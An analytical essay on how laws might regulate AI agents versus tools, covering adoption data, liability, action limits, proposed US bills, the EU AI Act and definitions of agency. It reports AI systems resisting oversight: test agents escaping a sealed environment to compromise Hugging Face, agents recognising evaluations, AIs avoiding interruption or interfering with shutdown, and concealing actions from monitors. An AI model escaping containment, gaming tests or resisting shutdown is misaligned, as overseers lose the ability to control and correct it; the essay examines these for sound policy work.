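Programmers have adopted agents quickly. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Very Much*, reports a study that found more than twice as much use of coding agents in new projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as the same researchers had found six months earlier. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public code contributions to agents by 1 December, up from 136.1 million by 28 August. That is a 66 per cent increase in about three months, but the rate is rough because Amplifying counts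 different units for different agents.

Anthropic also says that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use automatic checking submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review. The checking may not have caused the increase, because busy programmers may be more likely to turn it on. The figure also doesn't show whether the extra changes were useful.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effects of AI tools from writing code to releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools together, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Across four app marketplaces,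 more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Their separate estimates give a rough idea of how much a tools-only rule would have reduced releases. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types and is plainly a tool, raised releases by 10 per cent. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by 20 per cent. Together, these effects account for the whole 30 per cent increase (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32), so agents that finish tasks alone seem to have added little. A rule that allowed only autocomplete would have reduced these developers' releases by about 15 per cent (1 − 1.10/1.30). The reduction would probably have been smaller if the rule had also allowed agents whose every command a person approved.

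Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. Programming is also the most advanced use of generative AI, so the estimates may not apply to other work.

They explain the shortfall by the limited time people have to review and release code. Their estimate for how easily AI output can replace human effort, called the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which is low. Consider one stage of production in which AI output X and human effort H both start at 1 and have equal weight (the weights are invented). The stage produces:

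Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output goes up by about 24 per cent. Even with an unlimited supply of AI output, the increase would be only 26 per cent.

Gwern could reasonably claim this result as support, since the more code AI produces, the more a company gains by automating review. But until AI can review code well, an agent that never waits for anyone mostly adds to the code awaiting review. Many businesses keep people closely involved without any law requiring it. Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, as described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. These companies may be waiting for more reliable agents, in which case a tools-only rule will hold them back more as agents improve.

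### Competition, liability and limits on computation

A company that would prefer to keep people in charge may still use agents if its rivals do. One participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind." A licensing law removes some of this pressure because it binds every company in the market, but it can't remove the pressure from companies abroad. A foreign design firm could use agents at home and sell the finished designs more cheaply, without applying for a licence.

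Defenders of restrictions reply that the law can change what is profitable, for instance by imposing strict liability on the most autonomous, general and capable systems, as Aguirre proposes. Whether this would favour tools depends on how well the alternatives work. The catch rates in the table come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other figures are invented: each job would cause $200 of harm on average if nobody checked it, the owner's 100 minutes are worth $100, and injured customers win one case in ten when they have to prove fault.

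| Arrangement | Liability rule | Owner's time | Average compensation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no checks | Strict | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Agent with automatic checks | Strict | $0 | $22 | $22 |
| Owner approves each command | Fault-based | $100 | $17 | $117 |

Under strict liability, the company would switch from the unchecked agent to the one with automatic checks. It would choose human approval only if the average harm per job exceeded about $4,200. Liability would therefore make agents safer without turning many of them into tools. Customers would also be better off than under the owner's approval, because automatic checks leave $22 of harm per job instead of about $173.

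Limits on computation, by contrast, would hold back the most capable agents and tools alike, so a company would gain less by racing to build either. Companies would still have an incentive to turn a permitted model into an agent by running it in a loop. The effect of the limits on training methods is harder to predict. A developer with a fixed allowance of computation has more reason to let a system choose its own data, if that teaches it more per example. But Gwern acknowledges that such methods can require much more computation in training.

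Military competition is the hardest case for licensing, because a government may exempt its own armed forces. According to Gwern, the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose decisions people could audit only afterwards. A rival that expects the US to build such weapons has a reason to build them too.

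*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that restricting agents while promoting tools could make matters worse. Tools would keep getting better at planning, so whoever eventually built an agent could immediately connect it to a very capable planner. The essay raises the possibility of speeding up research on agents so that they arrive while planners are still weak. Its argument assumes that people will build agents anyway, which licensing is meant to prevent. The argument is stronger against a law that stops agents for a few years and then fails, especially if the law doesn't limit the planning ability of tools.

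## Regulating powers, autonomy levels or capability instead

Many people who want stricter rules for AI assume that companies will keep building agents. They would base the rules on factors such as the passwords an agent holds, how long it works alone or how capable its model is, rather than on whether a system is a tool.

### The powers people grant

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argued in Common Dreams in September 2026 that Congress should regulate what agents may do in the real world, such as hold credentials, run code, use a network or spend money. An assistant that summarises a memo would face light rules. An agent that can log in to a company's live systems would need limited credentials, a log of its actions, human approval for high-impact steps and a reliable way to shut it down.

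The regulator would rely mainly on a list of the system's permissions. Tsipursky thinks authority is easier to observe than intelligence, because a system either can reach a protected database or it can't. In the online shop, an inspector could check the hosting account's settings to see whether the program can delete anything, without knowing how clever the model is.

Perez's main example shows how such a list can mislead. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents in an environment it believed was sealed. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and that 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. An inspector who had read the agents' permissions beforehand would have concluded that they could not reach Hugging Face.

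Tsipursky also wants evaluators to test whether agents seek extra privileges or use tools in unintended ways. This would help, but a capable agent may recognise such tests, as Cohen warned. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can only read customers' records or only send email does little harm, but one that can do both can leak the whole database.

### How long an agent works alone

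Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. He thinks limits on training computation miss agents that get much of their ability from reasoning at length after training. The computation used while running is hard to count, because an agent can store a result and reuse it or pass it to another agent. A developer can record an agent's actions, even though nobody can observe everything the agent might affect.

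The developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take by itself, the maximum number it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter runs are safe. If a regulator has good evidence that every run of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk, it can allow runs of T actions. Osogami assumes that each action on the list is harmless in normal conditions, since the developer can leave out the dangerous ones. He worries that thousands of harmless actions, chosen by a good planner, could add up to a catastrophe.

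With a limit of 50, the program moving the shop's database would stop three times in its 200 commands so the owner could review its work. She would do three large reviews instead of 200 small ones, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people have more to contribute that way. The limit is also simpler than a scale of five autonomy levels or the ceilings on agency that Boddy and Joseph propose, because it is one number.

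The evidence is much harder to produce than the number. If an agent can choose among ten commands at each step, there are 100,000 possible runs of five commands and a million of six, so testers can only sample them. If they try 3,000 runs of a given length and see no disaster, they can be 95 per cent confident that disasters happen in fewer than about one run in 1,000. This might be good enough for a shop's database, but Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction, for which one in 1,000 is far too high. Going from T − 1 to T also assumes that risk rises gradually with length.

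It is also unclear what counts as one action. Osogami would let developers define this, and suggests leaving out internal steps such as producing a word of text. A program could write all 200 commands into one script and run it, which a lenient developer would count as a single action. Osogami partly addresses this by considering an agent unfit for deployment if its list of actions is so open-ended that nobody can show each one is safe. But permission to run any code is about as open-ended as a permission can be, so a regulator who applied this rule would have to refuse many of the coding agents that programmers use now.

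A company could also divide a long job among several agents, each within its limit. Osogami would count their actions together, using a graph that shows how one agent's work led to another's. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and he leaves open how to ensure that an agent stops at its limit.

### Capability and the proposed ban on superintelligence

The most far-reaching bill on capability comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI and a new federal agency. The ban would apply whether a system acts alone or only answers questions.

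The summary defines a system as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Press accounts give a slightly higher bar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the system must exceed human cognitive ability, so one that only equals it might be legal.

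For the pause, the House bill uses training computation. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold at 10^25 operations, which the head of the new department would adjust every year. A common rule of thumb, which Osogami cites, is that training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a short piece of text). Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

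6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

The pause would therefore cover models far behind the current leaders. Until the department had staff and safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released.

After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and further approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. This is full licensing, and the sponsors' summary does not make approval depend on whether a system is a tool.

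A developer can estimate computation fairly easily, but to enforce the ban, the department would have to compare a system with people in many fields, and then repeat the comparison for every version that somebody could easily make. Suppose a model does worse than experts when it answers immediately, but matches them after a week of further training and with a scaffold that lets it check its work. The department would have to decide whether a week of training counts as easy, and its testers would have to train the model for that week to find out that it can match experts.

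A tools-only rule would also have to account for easy modifications, as Aguirre's test for passive systems does. Modification is probably a bigger problem for tool status than for capability, because a few lines of code can turn an adviser into an agent, whereas raising a model from well below human level to above it usually takes much more work. Near the threshold, capability and tool status are about equally hard to judge.

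Tsipursky objects that under rules of this kind, developers will spend years arguing about definitions while they continue to release products. Those arguments could start at once. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the wording in the summary, a court might soon have had to decide whether OpenAI was already selling a banned product.

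Rules based on capability can also require safeguards instead of imposing a ban. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They also want shared standards, so that cautious companies don't lose ground to careless ones.

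Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September and Casar the House bill a day later. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, then called for Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda on their first day. Sanders repeated the demand on the Senate floor on 2 December. Bills that have not passed expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump has resisted this kind of oversight.

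### Registration and loyalty

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released on 29 June 2026, treats agents as representatives of consumers. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agents. Online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let people use agents they choose to shop, pick content or change account settings. An Amazon customer, for example, could use an independent agent. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests rather than Amazon's.

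The duty begins when software acts for a user on one of these platforms. The provider would first have to register the software with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agent would have to record its actions in real time, protect the user's data and get her permission before delegating to another agent. It could not benefit itself at her expense. Independent bodies could certify an agent, and a court would then presume that it met these duties unless someone proved otherwise.

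Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty. Suppose an agent buys a $42 kettle for a customer who asked for a good cheap one. The record of the purchase doesn't show whether the agent passed over a similar kettle at $35 because the seller of the $42 kettle pays the agent's provider a commission. An auditor could run the same request many times with and without the commission and compare the results, but would first have to suspect that there was one.

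Loyalty also doesn't protect other people. An agent that broke into a rival shop to get a list of customers might be serving its owner faithfully. The draft addresses a real conflict of interest that a tools-only rule would miss, since a chat assistant can also recommend the wrong kettle. But it wasn't written to prevent catastrophes. Warner released it to collect comments before formally introducing a bill, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

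### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents fall under the Act because it defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate, and systems intended for use in eight sensitive areas, including education and the courts, though systems in these areas are exempt if they only perform certain preparatory tasks.

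High-risk status in these areas depends on intended use, which is hard to determine for a program that can do almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider limited its purpose and excluded high-risk uses in all its documents. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the instructions showed people how to grade exams with the system. The high-risk duties don't take effect until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

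The developer of the underlying model has separate duties if the model is among the most capable. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. Developers who follow it test their models with tools and scaffolds attached, and always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. So the regulator's evidence includes what the model can do as an agent, even if the developer sells it as a chatbot.

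Gardhouse and her co-authors think the Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a product stays much the same after its release. Their example is a vending machine run by Claude, Anthropic's model, in Anthropic's own office. Claude lost money at first by selling metal cubes below cost, but did much better after Anthropic improved the system. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Even a careful test in Anthropic's office would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved at the newspaper.

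The Act partly allows for this. A customer who changes a system's purpose and makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documents and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be changed in that way. But a customer can make an agent much more dangerous without changing its purpose. If the shop owner gives her agent the passwords to her bank account so that it can pay the hosting bill, its purpose is still to move a database.

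### Duties to keep agents stoppable

Another approach is to require companies to be able to stop agents that go wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, covers a system only if its training and development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) mentions autonomous "agentic" systems as a reason for the bill, but autonomy is not one of the bill's criteria for coverage.

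A covered company would have to be able to cut off a user, stop the model from running and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include an AI interfering with an order to shut it down, concealing its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

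The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped, though a lawyer could argue that the test ended once they reached the internet. OpenAI also might not have counted as a covered company for the model the agents ran on, because it was an unreleased research model that presumably had no revenue of its own. The bill requires the Secretary to update these definitions every year, and the definition of a covered company seems to need updating.

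Perez argues that providing an off switch is the easy part of stopping an AI system. His study used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80 per cent of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible in principle, deepfakes and fraud mostly continued because no one had clear legal authority to intervene, while agents and physical machines mostly continued because people lacked the technical means to stop them. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did the classifying, but the difference suggests that agents need engineering requirements as well as new legal powers.

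Stopping the shop's agent would take several steps. The model's developer can stop the model, but a script the agent has already started may keep running on the hosting company's computers. The passwords still work until somebody cancels them. If the agent is stopped halfway through the move, some orders may be in the old database and some in the new one. The EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may start again.

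A capable agent can also work out how people would stop it and try to prevent them, whereas a train resists its brakes only through momentum. Perez cites research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that a program trained by reward can learn to avoid interruptions if they happen repeatedly. He therefore wants several independent places to stop an agent, including at the companies that supply its computing power, and fallback arrangements that don't rely on AI. Cancelling a password at the hosting company, for instance, works even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

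### What the tool advocates can reply

The six approaches treat the shop's chat window (A) and its unsupervised agent (D) quite differently:

| Rule | Configuration A | Configuration D |
|---|---|---|
| Powers granted | Lightest duties | Strict controls, because it has passwords and network access |
| Length of autonomous operation | Nothing to count | Legal only up to a limit that shorter runs have shown to be safe |
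| Sanders–Casar bill | Banned, or in need of approval, if the model is capable enough | Same as A |
| Draft AI AGENT Act | Outside the draft, since the owner does everything herself | Covered only if the hosting company is a large platform |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if the provider hasn't excluded high-risk uses | Same as A |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered if the model passes the cost and revenue thresholds | Same as A, but harder to stop |

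Only the rules on powers and on length reliably separate the two. A supporter of tool status can reply that permissions can change after the regulator approves a system. The shop's program might have read-only access when it is approved. A week later the owner, tired of typing commands, might add the password that allows deletion. A limit of 50 actions is also a setting that someone can change to 5,000.

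This is true, but a licence for configuration B has the same problem unless it takes easy modifications into account, because the approval step is also a setting. Rules on powers have a practical advantage because the developer would not be the only one monitoring compliance. The hosting company issues the passwords and the bank authorises the payments, so a law could require them to check an agent's approval before giving it access.

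The supporter has a stronger reply to capability rules, because measuring a model's capability does not show who controls its actions. In configuration A, even the best model in the world can't delete the shop's database unless the owner types the command, whereas a mediocre model in configuration D can delete it without her. A threshold set for superintelligence would never apply to that mediocre model. But a tools-only rule has the opposite gap, because it would allow a very capable adviser that could persuade the owner to type the command herself. A government could use capability to decide which models need approval and powers to decide what each deployment must do, but someone would still have to notice when an owner gave a system new powers by adding a password.

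## Whether "tool" can be defined for a general-purpose model

A regulator needs definitions of "tool" and "agent" to notice when a tool has become an agent, but neither term has a universally accepted definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents, one of which states that agentic AI still had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025. Singapore acknowledged in its January 2026 framework for agents that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead listed common features, such as some independent planning and action over several steps. The framework includes searching the web as an example of an action, so a chat assistant that reads one search result and then searches again would have these features.

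Not everyone has to agree on a licensing authority's definition of "tool", but the definition has to classify real products consistently. The online shop example includes four products to classify: the chat window (A), the assistant that needs the owner's approval for every command (B), the loop that needs approval only to spend money (C) and the agent that works alone for days (D).

### The purpose a developer declares

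The simplest definition is based on intended use, so a system is a tool if its developer means it to inform or assist people. The regulator would judge that intent from the advertisements and instructions. A would pass, and B probably would too. C and D would fail if the developer sold them in that form. But if the owner had bought access to a chat model and written the loop herself, C and D would also pass, because the model's developer never intended that use.

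Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare how eleven legal and policy frameworks describe agents. They criticise the EU AI Act for relying on intended purpose, because an agent works out its steps as it goes and its developer can't foresee them. This objection is weaker against a tools-only rule. A developer can honestly promise that a chat assistant only gives advice, even without foreseeing all of that advice, but the promise doesn't bind the customer.

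### The software around the model

Osmond and Jego would use architecture to tell tools from agents. They argue that a model becomes an agent when a scaffold runs it in a loop with access to other programs. On this view, a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while a small, old model has a lot if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. An engineer can check for a loop and connected programs without any theory of the model's goals.

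A is a tool because it has no loop and no connected programs. B, C and D have both, so a definition based on components would make them agents. But Osmond and Jego also describe autonomy as the absence of a confirmation step between the model's text and the execution of a command. By that description B is a tool, because its scaffold pauses for confirmation before each command.

One line of code can decide whether a system is a tool or an agent. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing the code of agent programs, includes a sample program that can send email. The developer has set "require_approval" to "always" for the email function, so a human must approve its use.

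The sample also has a research agent, which can search the web but has no email function. It can hand its work to the agent that has one, and the two share a memory. An inspector who looked only at the research agent would find a harmless search program, so legislators would have to define a system as including everything it can pass work to.

Using a loop as the criterion for an agent can misclassify systems in both directions. Putting all 200 of the shop's commands into one script, which could get round a limit on actions, also removes the loop. A research assistant that only writes reports has a loop if it searches step by step. Memory is no better as a criterion, because Osmond and Jego explain that an agent's "memory" is usually stored text that software adds to the prompt, and a chat window can have that too. A regulator could add to the definition that an agent must have permission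 to change something, but the definition would then depend mostly on the system's powers.

### What the user does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy by the user's part in the work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, they describe five roles:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the system for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the system's part at any time.
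3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the system leads.
4. An approver hears from the system only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. An observer can watch the system and switch it off in an emergency, but can't change what it does.

In A the owner is an operator, in C an approver, and in D an observer if she can do nothing except switch the system off. B is harder to place. She approves commands, as at level 4, but a level 1 system must also wait for approval before it carries out anything it suggests. With the same software, B is at level 1 if she plans the move and asks for one command at a time, but much closer to level 4 if the model plans everything and she clicks "yes" 200 times.

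Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from a system's capability and the range of actions it can take. A program whose only tool is a calculator can take few actions, but it is highly autonomous if it processes figures all day without supervision. A rule that licensed only systems with low autonomy would exclude this program.

Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems. If the shop owner had a second program approve the commands, the first could stay at level 4 with no person involved. This suits engineers designing groups of agents, but a licensing law would have to say that the user is human.

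### Four scores instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to affect the surroundings. Goal complexity concerns how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They give scores for four systems:

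| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to other programs | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The efficacy score combines how much a system can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on physical objects. The chat-only system scores 2 rather than 0 because its text influences what people do. A system with comprehensive influence that acted only through people would score 4, the same as the self-driving car. Counting influence through people is an advantage over the other definitions, most of which would class a very persuasive adviser as a tool.

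Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't propose a line between tools and agents, but a regulator could license only the systems they scored 2 or less for both autonomy and efficacy. ChatGPT-3.5 would then qualify, but Claude with access to other programs would not, and neither would AlphaGo, which can only play Go.

In the shop example, the autonomy scores are roughly 2 for A and B, 3 for C and 5 for D. Generality is the same for all four because they share a model. Efficacy is harder to score because when the agent in D deletes a database, its action doesn't fit the scale's categories of acting in a simulation, through a person or on a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their efficacy scores initial guidance and expect others to refine them.

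A law based on levels would need a cut-off, and Osmond and Jego warn against setting it too high. They argue that defining agentic AI as level 4 or 5 would in practice create a safe harbour for level 3 systems, which already plan and carry out many steps in a loop. They do not identify the scale they mean, and a law that started at "level 4" could cover or exempt Configuration C depending on the scale its drafters used. C is at level 4 on the scale based on the user's role, but scores 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. In the Hugging Face ranking it is at level 4, or level 5 if it writes and runs its own code.

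Osmond and Jego would drop levels because they regard the loop as a difference in kind. But their proposed definition includes the words "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. It is hard to see how they could avoid this, because a system that pauses before every command has the same loop as one that pauses after every fifty.

### Whether the system pursues a goal

Other researchers define an agent by its goals, regardless of what its user does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

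Their worked example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If somebody then starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, a mouse that has had enough attempts to learn this will go left, which shows that the cheese was the reason for its choice.

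A thermostat fails the test because, if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different system, but the system usually doesn't adapt once training ends.

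They do not apply the test to a language model, where the result is less obvious. The model's weights are fixed too, but its output depends on what people tell it. Suppose the shop owner tells the model that her hosting company has swapped two commands, so that "archive" deletes files and "delete" archives them. A competent model would then propose "delete" when she wants files archived. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt when told of a change. By that standard, the model is an agent in all four configurations, including the chat window.

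If nobody mentions the swap, the model can still detect it in B, C and D, because the scaffold returns the result of each command. In A, the model has no evidence of the swap until the owner says her files are gone. This version of the test therefore separates A from B, C and D, unless the owner pastes each result into the chat.

Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, would probably also count as an agent, because it recommends a different route when new data show that a road has become slow. A regulator who refused licences to every system that adapts in this way would have to exclude Google Maps.

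### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute a goal to something if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction over a random guess:

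MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π_m(D | Pa_D) − ln(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

U is the suspected goal and π is the system's actual behaviour. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information the system can base it on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. π_m is an imaginary system that achieves U to some degree and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The "max" means that the calculation considers every possible degree of success and keeps the imaginary system that best predicts the real one. E_π is an average over what the real system does.

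Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best imaginary mouse does the same, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves is:

(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because the score measures consistency in either direction.

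Suppose the model in the shop now chooses between a command that moves some data correctly and one that doesn't. If it chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19 per command, or about 39 over 200 commands, assuming each one counts separately towards the goal.

The score doesn't depend on who runs the command, so the same choices earn the same score in A as in D. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a goal's value by a constant leaves the score unchanged. So if the owner ran only one suggestion in ten, picked at random, the model would have a tenth of the influence on her database but the same score. The score would drop to zero only if she ignored every suggestion, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect.

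MEG may be more useful for investigating an adviser's goals. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in some unknown way. An extended version of the measure can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's actions. Enlarging the class can raise the top score but never lower it, so a regulator would need to choose the class before seeing the results. The published experiments are small, and a general-purpose model would need a much larger calculation.

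### Where the system ends

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and co-authors argue that every judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that includes where a system stops and its surroundings begin, and what counts as the source of an action. For example, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether its designers count as part of it. Abel and co-authors consider these choices arbitrary and leave a precise mathematical account of frames for later research.

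Suppose the owner in B approves a command that deletes the wrong file. An investigator could attribute the deletion to her, because the command would not have run without her approval. The investigator could also reasonably attribute it to the model, because the model chose the file. If the investigator treats the owner, the model and the scaffold as one system, that system pursued a goal over 200 steps, even though the model alone only generated text from the text it was given.

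A legal definition is still possible. Legislators often settle questions that have no natural answer, such as the age at which someone becomes an adult. Engineers can't discover the boundary of an AI system, so legislators would have to define the system as including the scaffold and the connected programs but not the person. They would also have to decide whether an approval still counts as a person's decision if she gives it without reading the command.

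### "Can easily be made to"

All these definitions describe a system as it stands, but Aguirre's test for strong autonomy also covers a system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks without much oversight. He thinks GPT-4 does not qualify. But since 2023 people had been running it in a loop with AutoGPT, a free program his essay mentions, so it was already easy to make GPT-4 attempt many-step tasks.

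Aguirre's example makes sense if "perform" means finishing the task reasonably often. He wrote in 2025 that autonomy, including long-range planning, lagged behind AI systems' other abilities, so he probably thought GPT-4 could start long tasks but not reliably finish them. On this reading, though, a system's classification depends on how good its model is. The product could stop being a tool if the developer switched to a better model, even if the chat window stayed the same.

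Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and scaffolds are easy to get, so the phrase, read strictly, covers most capable general-purpose models. A strict tools-only rule that used the phrase would come close to banning them.

A looser reading would cover only changes that a customer can make in the product's own settings. The chat window would still count as a tool, regardless of what a programmer could build with the same model. B would also count as a tool if the owner couldn't switch off the approvals. This rule would rule out few systems other than those already sold as agents.

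A regulator could choose a point in between by putting numbers in the definition. For example, it could classify a system as an agent if a skilled programmer, given a week and $1,000 of computing, could get it to finish at least half of a set of day-long jobs. A model that finished 30 per cent of the jobs after a week of the programmer's work and 60 per cent after a month would be a tool under this rule but an agent under a one-month rule. Either time limit would be arbitrary, but developers would know what it was.

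The regulator would also have to specify what access the programmer has to the model. Someone with only a chat window has to copy text back and forth, or write a program that does so and risk the provider detecting it. A customer who can call the model from other software needs only a short loop to run it as an agent. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model. The same model might therefore qualify as a tool when it is available only through a chat window, but not once its weights were public.

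The definitions sort the shop's configurations as follows (the autonomy scores are rough estimates):

| Definition | A: chat window | B: every command approved | C: loop with one checkpoint | D: unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Tool | Probably a tool | Agent, unless the owner built the loop | Agent, unless the owner built the loop |
| Loop and connected programs | Tool | Agent | Agent | Agent |
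| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Level 1 | Level 1 or 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Autonomy score (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Adapts when told of a change (Kenton and colleagues) | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | No cut-off; same score for same choices | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
| Aguirre's phrase, read strictly, with a capable model | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
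| Aguirre's phrase, read loosely | Tool | Tool, if approvals can't be switched off | Agent | Agent |

B causes the most disagreement. This is a serious problem for a tools-only rule, because a company would design a product like B if it wanted to sell something close to an agent and still get a licence.

### Weights, system or deployment

A regulator could license a model's weights, a system that a developer sells, or each customer's deployment. Osmond and Jego describe a case that shows why the choice matters. A company takes a model whose weights anyone can download, puts it in a loop and lets it change a live database. The company, which did not train the model, has built an agent that the model's developer never supplied. Osmond and Jego argue that the EU AI Act gives no clear way to assign liability for what the agent does.

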